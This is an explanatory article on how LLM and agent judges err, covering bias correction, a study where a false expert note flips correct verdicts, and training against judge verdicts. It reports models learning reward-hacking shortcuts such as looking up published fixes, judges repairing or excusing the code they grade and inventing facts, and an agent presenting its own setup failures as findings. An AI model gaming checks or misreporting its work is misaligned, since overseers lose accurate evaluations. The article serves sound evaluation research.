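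Comparing two agents is riskier than scoring one, because a judge may grade one agent's work less accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

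Correcting each agent's score separately can make a comparison between agents less accurate, even when both scores improve. In one of Wang, Xue and colleagues' tests, the judge underestimated Qwen by 6.50 points and Claude by 5.83. These errors nearly canceled, so the difference between their scores was off by only 0.67 points. After correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high, so the difference was off by 6.89.

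Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the difference directly. People label both agents' work on a random sample of tasks, while the judge grades both agents on every task. The estimated lead is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_S + \hat{\beta}\,(\bar{Z} - \bar{Z}_S)$$

$\bar{Y}_S$ is the lead on the sampled tasks according to people. $\bar{Z}$ and $\bar{Z}_S$ are the lead according to the judge, on all tasks and on the sample. If the judge finds a larger lead in the sample than overall, the sample probably contains too many tasks that suit the leading agent, and the formula lowers the estimate. A constant error in the judge's lead cancels out. The weight $\hat{\beta}$ is calculated from the labeled tasks and is small when the judge's verdicts poorly predict people's.

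With 50 labeled tasks (100 runs), this reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with human labels alone. It also identified the better agent with 95% confidence in 48% to 62% of repeated samples, up from 41%. In the remaining samples, 50 labeled tasks were too few to settle which agent was better, even though the true lead was more than 10 points.

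## How agent judges go wrong

An agent judge can make a mistake at any point in the checking loop that You and colleagues describe. The table gives examples for the spreadsheet `sales.xlsx`.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong thing checked | The judge confirms that the file exists but doesn't open it, and the file is empty | False pass |
| Weak evidence | The judge reads the first 100 rows, and the last 10 records are missing | False pass |
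| Result misread | The judge's script stops with a message about a missing library, and the judge blames the file | False fail |
| Correct finding ignored | The judge finds all 12,000 records but fails the file because a reviewer's note calls it incomplete | False fail |

Better tools mostly help with the first two errors. In the other two, the judge has the information it needs but uses it badly, which is usually how DeepSeek went wrong in AJ-Bench. An error can also carry over into later judgments through a judge's memory, or spread to other judges in a discussion.

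### Poor checks and misread results

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how an agent judge went wrong when grading whole programs that other models had written from a specification. The team compared its scores with results from the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task. They revised the judge's instructions several times, each time to fix a recurring fault:

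1. The judge read the code without running it, and passed programs that only looked correct.
2. It tested single functions but not the whole program, so it gave good scores to programs that failed on startup.
3. It confused its role with the author's. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the tests already in the project instead of writing its own, or made excuses for failed tests.
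4. It read so much of the code that it paid too little attention to the relevant parts.

A fifth revision, which added long lists of prohibited commands and other rules, made the judge worse. The judge picked the program with the best test results on 57.9% of tasks after the first revision, 67.4% after the fourth, and 59.6% after the fifth. Some of this variation may be noise, since a newer Qwen judge varied by about 10 percentage points between repeated runs. The average loss from picking the wrong program also hardly changed between the first and fourth revisions.

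A judge can also mistake a fault in its own setup for a fault in the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a similar error in *We tried to automate Epoch*. GPT-6 Astra, running an experiment on other models for the research group Epoch AI, set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra was doing research, but a judge that made this error would give good work a failing grade.

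### A false note from an expert

Judges often receive comments along with the work, such as a remark by an earlier reviewer or the result of a cheaper first screening. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when such a comment is wrong. Their judges had the full trajectory and tools for checking the work, such as database queries, code execution or web search. The experiment had three steps:

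1. The judge graded each trajectory three times, and the team took the majority verdict.
2. The team added a sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge graded the trajectory three more times, and the team again took the majority.
3. The team compared both verdicts with a reference label from the benchmark's own checks, which didn't depend on the judge.

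No expert had reviewed the work. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict was right. Brown and colleagues call a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one a "harmful flip". The table shows what share of each judge's correct verdicts became harmful flips, on about 980 trajectories.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
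|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench, Postgres | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| AJ-Bench, files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| AJ-Bench, deep search | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average of the five | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus. Some individual results were higher, and Qwen3 reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on Postgres tasks.

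A judge's accuracy without the note poorly predicted how well it would resist the note. Opus was the most accurate of the four without it, with 76.3% of its verdicts correct. If a false note were added to every case a judge had gotten right, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%, the highest.

Some of the flips may be noise, because three new runs without the note could also produce a different majority. But Sonnet's 3% on SWE-bench Verified suggests that noise alone rarely changes its verdicts there. The note's wording also made a large difference. When the writer admitted they had only skimmed the work, the note overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert.

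On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes claiming success. On Postgres tasks, notes claiming failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while notes claiming success overturned 34% of correct fails. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, with 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails overturned. Brown and colleagues suggest that the trajectories there often contained passing tests, which made it harder to persuade a judge that the work had failed.

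In a separate test, Sonnet had to mark which kinds of error a failed trajectory contained. When told in a note that certain errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. When only asked to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. It is therefore safer for an evaluator to phrase a concern as something to check, though even that affects the result.

### When deferring to an expert is reasonable

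The judges had no way to know that the expert was invented, and some deference to a real expert would be sensible. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, the probability that the expert is right is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.25}{0.90 \times 0.25 + 0.10 \times 0.75} = 75\%$$

By this calculation, the judge should usually defer. But the calculation treats all of the judge's verdicts as equally reliable, and a verdict based on a direct count deserves more confidence than the judge's average verdict. The note also didn't name any defect that the judge could look for.

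### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

In one task, an agent had to add 200 customers to a database. Without the note, the judge counted 200 new rows, checked their ID numbers and required values, compared some records with the original data, and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99.

With the note, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and got the same results. It wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", but added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". It gave the work a failing grade with a confidence of 0.7.

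Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. They had three models, including Opus itself, compare the judge's runs with and without the note and vote on which of three mechanisms explained each harmful flip.

- **Over-trust.** The judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note.
- **Fabrication.** The judge invents a fact or requirement to support the note. In one case, an agent had correctly sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed this but then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real grader would look elsewhere. Its own commands had shown that this folder was the one under evaluation.
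- **Stopping early.** The judge investigates less thoroughly and settles for evidence that fits the note. An agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but made its own tables with 12 rows. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying that the work was complete, it saw the real tables in a list but never opened them, and gave 95.

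Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful flips, while the open-weight judges' flips were spread more widely across the three mechanisms. To check the models' labels, three people classified 97 flips without seeing the models' answers. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to fabrication. The models' vote matched theirs in 74% of cases, but the models labelled 26 flips as fabrication and the people only 9, so fabrication is probably rarer than the models' labels suggest.

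Over-trust is harder to notice when the judge doesn't mention the expert in its reasons. In another task, an agent had to identify five East Asian string instruments at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted this answer in two of three runs without the note but rejected it in all three runs with the note, even though it had found the same information.

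### More investigation, more flips

The Claude judges were more likely to make a harmful flip in runs where they took more turns, with a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlation was negative for the open-weight judges, at −0.12 for Qwen3 and −0.27 for GPT-OSS.

This may be because another check can help a judge that tends to stop early, while a judge that already has the right answer may use its extra turns to look for whatever the expert supposedly saw. In the database task, the judge called the evidence clear and then ran more checks to reconcile it with the expert's claim.

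But the correlations are weak, and even the correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The judges also decided how long to investigate, so difficult cases may have caused both the longer runs and the flips. Telling Claude to do fewer checks therefore might not help. Still, a long investigation isn't good evidence that a judge has resisted a misleading note.

### Warnings also prevent corrections

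When the judge's first verdict was wrong, the opposing note sometimes led the judge to correct it. In one task, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With the note, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't there and failed the answer.

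About a third of these helpful flips came from a new check like this one. In another 38%, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had. In the remaining 29%, it simply followed the note, which happened to be right.

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the note's influence on Sonnet:

| | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to rely on earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
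| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite an observation for each condition | 16% | 19% |
| Second model call to audit every "fail" | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best against harmful flips, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful ones. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on the judge. In the main experiment, Sonnet made 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones, so the notes barely changed its overall accuracy. Opus made 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones and would have more to gain from a warning, but the team tested these measures only on Sonnet. They also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading comments.

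### Preference for a model's own work

A model may also favor its own work. This isn't bias when that work is better, so researchers need an outside standard to measure the bias. Pombal and colleagues used test results as that standard when they measured GPT-5's leniency toward its own programs.

A model may prefer its own work because it recognizes and favors its own style. It may also miss the same flaws as a judge that it missed as an author. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, Hong, Burnham and Bye found that Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph where a human designer had made a simple one. If the model doesn't notice the clutter when judging, it has no reason to lower the graph's score.

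More capable models may not judge other models' work more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

The experiment with the expert's note also showed a possible sign of self-preference. Sonnet had written the trajectories for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Brown and colleagues point out that it changed its verdicts on them less often than Opus did. But Sonnet also changed its verdicts much less often than Opus on the file and Postgres tasks, which used other agents' trajectories, so it may be harder to sway in general.

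An agent judge that runs tests can still miss errors, because a model that overlooked a case when writing a program may overlook it again when choosing what to test.

### When agents learn from the verdicts

If developers train an agent on a judge's verdicts, or repeatedly select the versions the judge prefers, the agent's work changes in response to the judge. In an invented example, a judge passes 90% of good work and 10% of ordinary bad work, but never detects one kind of fault.

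| Out of 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 50 | 30 |
| Ordinary bad work | 40 | 10 |
| Bad work with the unnoticed fault | 10 | 60 |
| Attempts the judge passes | 59 | 88 |
| Correct verdicts | 81 | 36 |

Training favors whatever passes most often, which here is work with a fault the judge misses. The pass rate therefore rises while the amount of good work falls. The judge hasn't changed, but it now rejects 13% of bad work, down from 72%, so any correction based on its earlier error rates would be wrong.

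The Qwen team found a similar pattern when they trained a coding model with test results as the reward. The model learned to take shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. In a second version of the training, a monitor read each trajectory and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
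| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no suspected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the model trained without a monitor. But the same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and counted them afterward, so the second model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. To reduce this risk, the team had an agent regularly review new trajectories during training and add any shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

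Models can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge is itself a model. In one experiment that trained models to build web pages, judges that relied on code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more of it. With a judge that saw the pages in use, code length stayed stable and the models scored better on test tasks. This is good evidence for judging software by how it behaves, although a model could still learn to exploit other weaknesses in such a judge.

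False passes do the most harm when developers keep only accepted work as training data. In reinforcement learning, the judge also has to rank attempts correctly and give them different scores. If it gives everything the same low score, the agent has nothing to learn from.

A judge can be better than another at picking the best program for a task but worse at rating programs. In the experiment with whole programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best program for 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 54.5%. But the programs that DeepSeek rated 8 or higher had a slightly higher average test score (0.611) than those that Qwen rated 8 or higher (0.595).

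The team also used an agent judge to select training data. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the judge had rated 8 or higher scored 23.5 on a coding benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of attempts chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 attempts scored 24.8 but took more computing power to train. The judge was somewhat useful when training was limited.

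*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed judge can stay effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep updating the judge and the agent together. The paper's few training runs can't prove such a general claim, but they are a good reason to retest a judge whenever the agent changes.

### Isolation and limited permissions

Text from the agent under test can influence its judge, so evaluators should treat everything the agent leaves behind as untrusted.

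*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, applies this principle to the agent's code. Its graders rebuild each program from the source files instead of using a finished copy from the workspace, and they measure speed with their own tools. If the task was to upgrade a web application to a new version of the Rails framework, the grader gets the version number from the running application rather than from a settings file, which could be wrong. The benchmark's creators also tested their graders during development with submissions designed to pass without doing the work.

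The Qwen team protected its agents' environment by removing project history from after the date of each task, since that history might contain the fix, and by turning off network access where the task didn't need it. These measures weren't enough on their own, so the team added the monitor.

The judge's access also needs limits. Read-only access to the original workspace prevents it from repairing the code it is supposed to grade. It shouldn't be able to edit the requirements or reference labels, or have passwords it doesn't need for its checks. Some judges need network access to verify claims, so evaluators have to set permissions according to the requirements.

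Evaluators can also control when the judge sees other people's opinions. The judge could record its findings and a first verdict before it receives any earlier review. To change that verdict later, it would have to name the new observation that justified the change. This might preserve corrections like the one about the director's list, where the note led to a new check. Brown and colleagues didn't test this procedure, and their simpler rule that the judge must cite evidence had little effect on harmful flips.

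### Spot checks by people

People should grade a random sample of the judge's cases to estimate how often it is wrong. They should do so before seeing its verdicts, because research cited by Brown and colleagues has found that people tend to defer to automated advice.

A reviewer who checks only a small sample of a judge's passes can miss a serious problem. If 5% of the passes are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 at random has a $0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$ chance of finding no errors. Finding none in 60 is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than about 5% of the judge's passes are wrong, but the rate could still be 1% or 2%.

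Reviewers can find more errors by also checking cases that look suspicious. In the database task, the judge wrote in its notes that the migration had succeeded, but its verdict was "fail". A reviewer could spot that contradiction without repeating the database checks. If the judge stopped early, its notes may look consistent, so the reviewer also has to look for decisive checks that are missing.

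When an agent trains on the judge's verdicts, the work the judge accepted deserves the most attention, because any shortcut that fooled the judge would be there. Reviewers need to draw new samples as training continues, since the agent may have learned to produce faults that were rare or absent in earlier samples.
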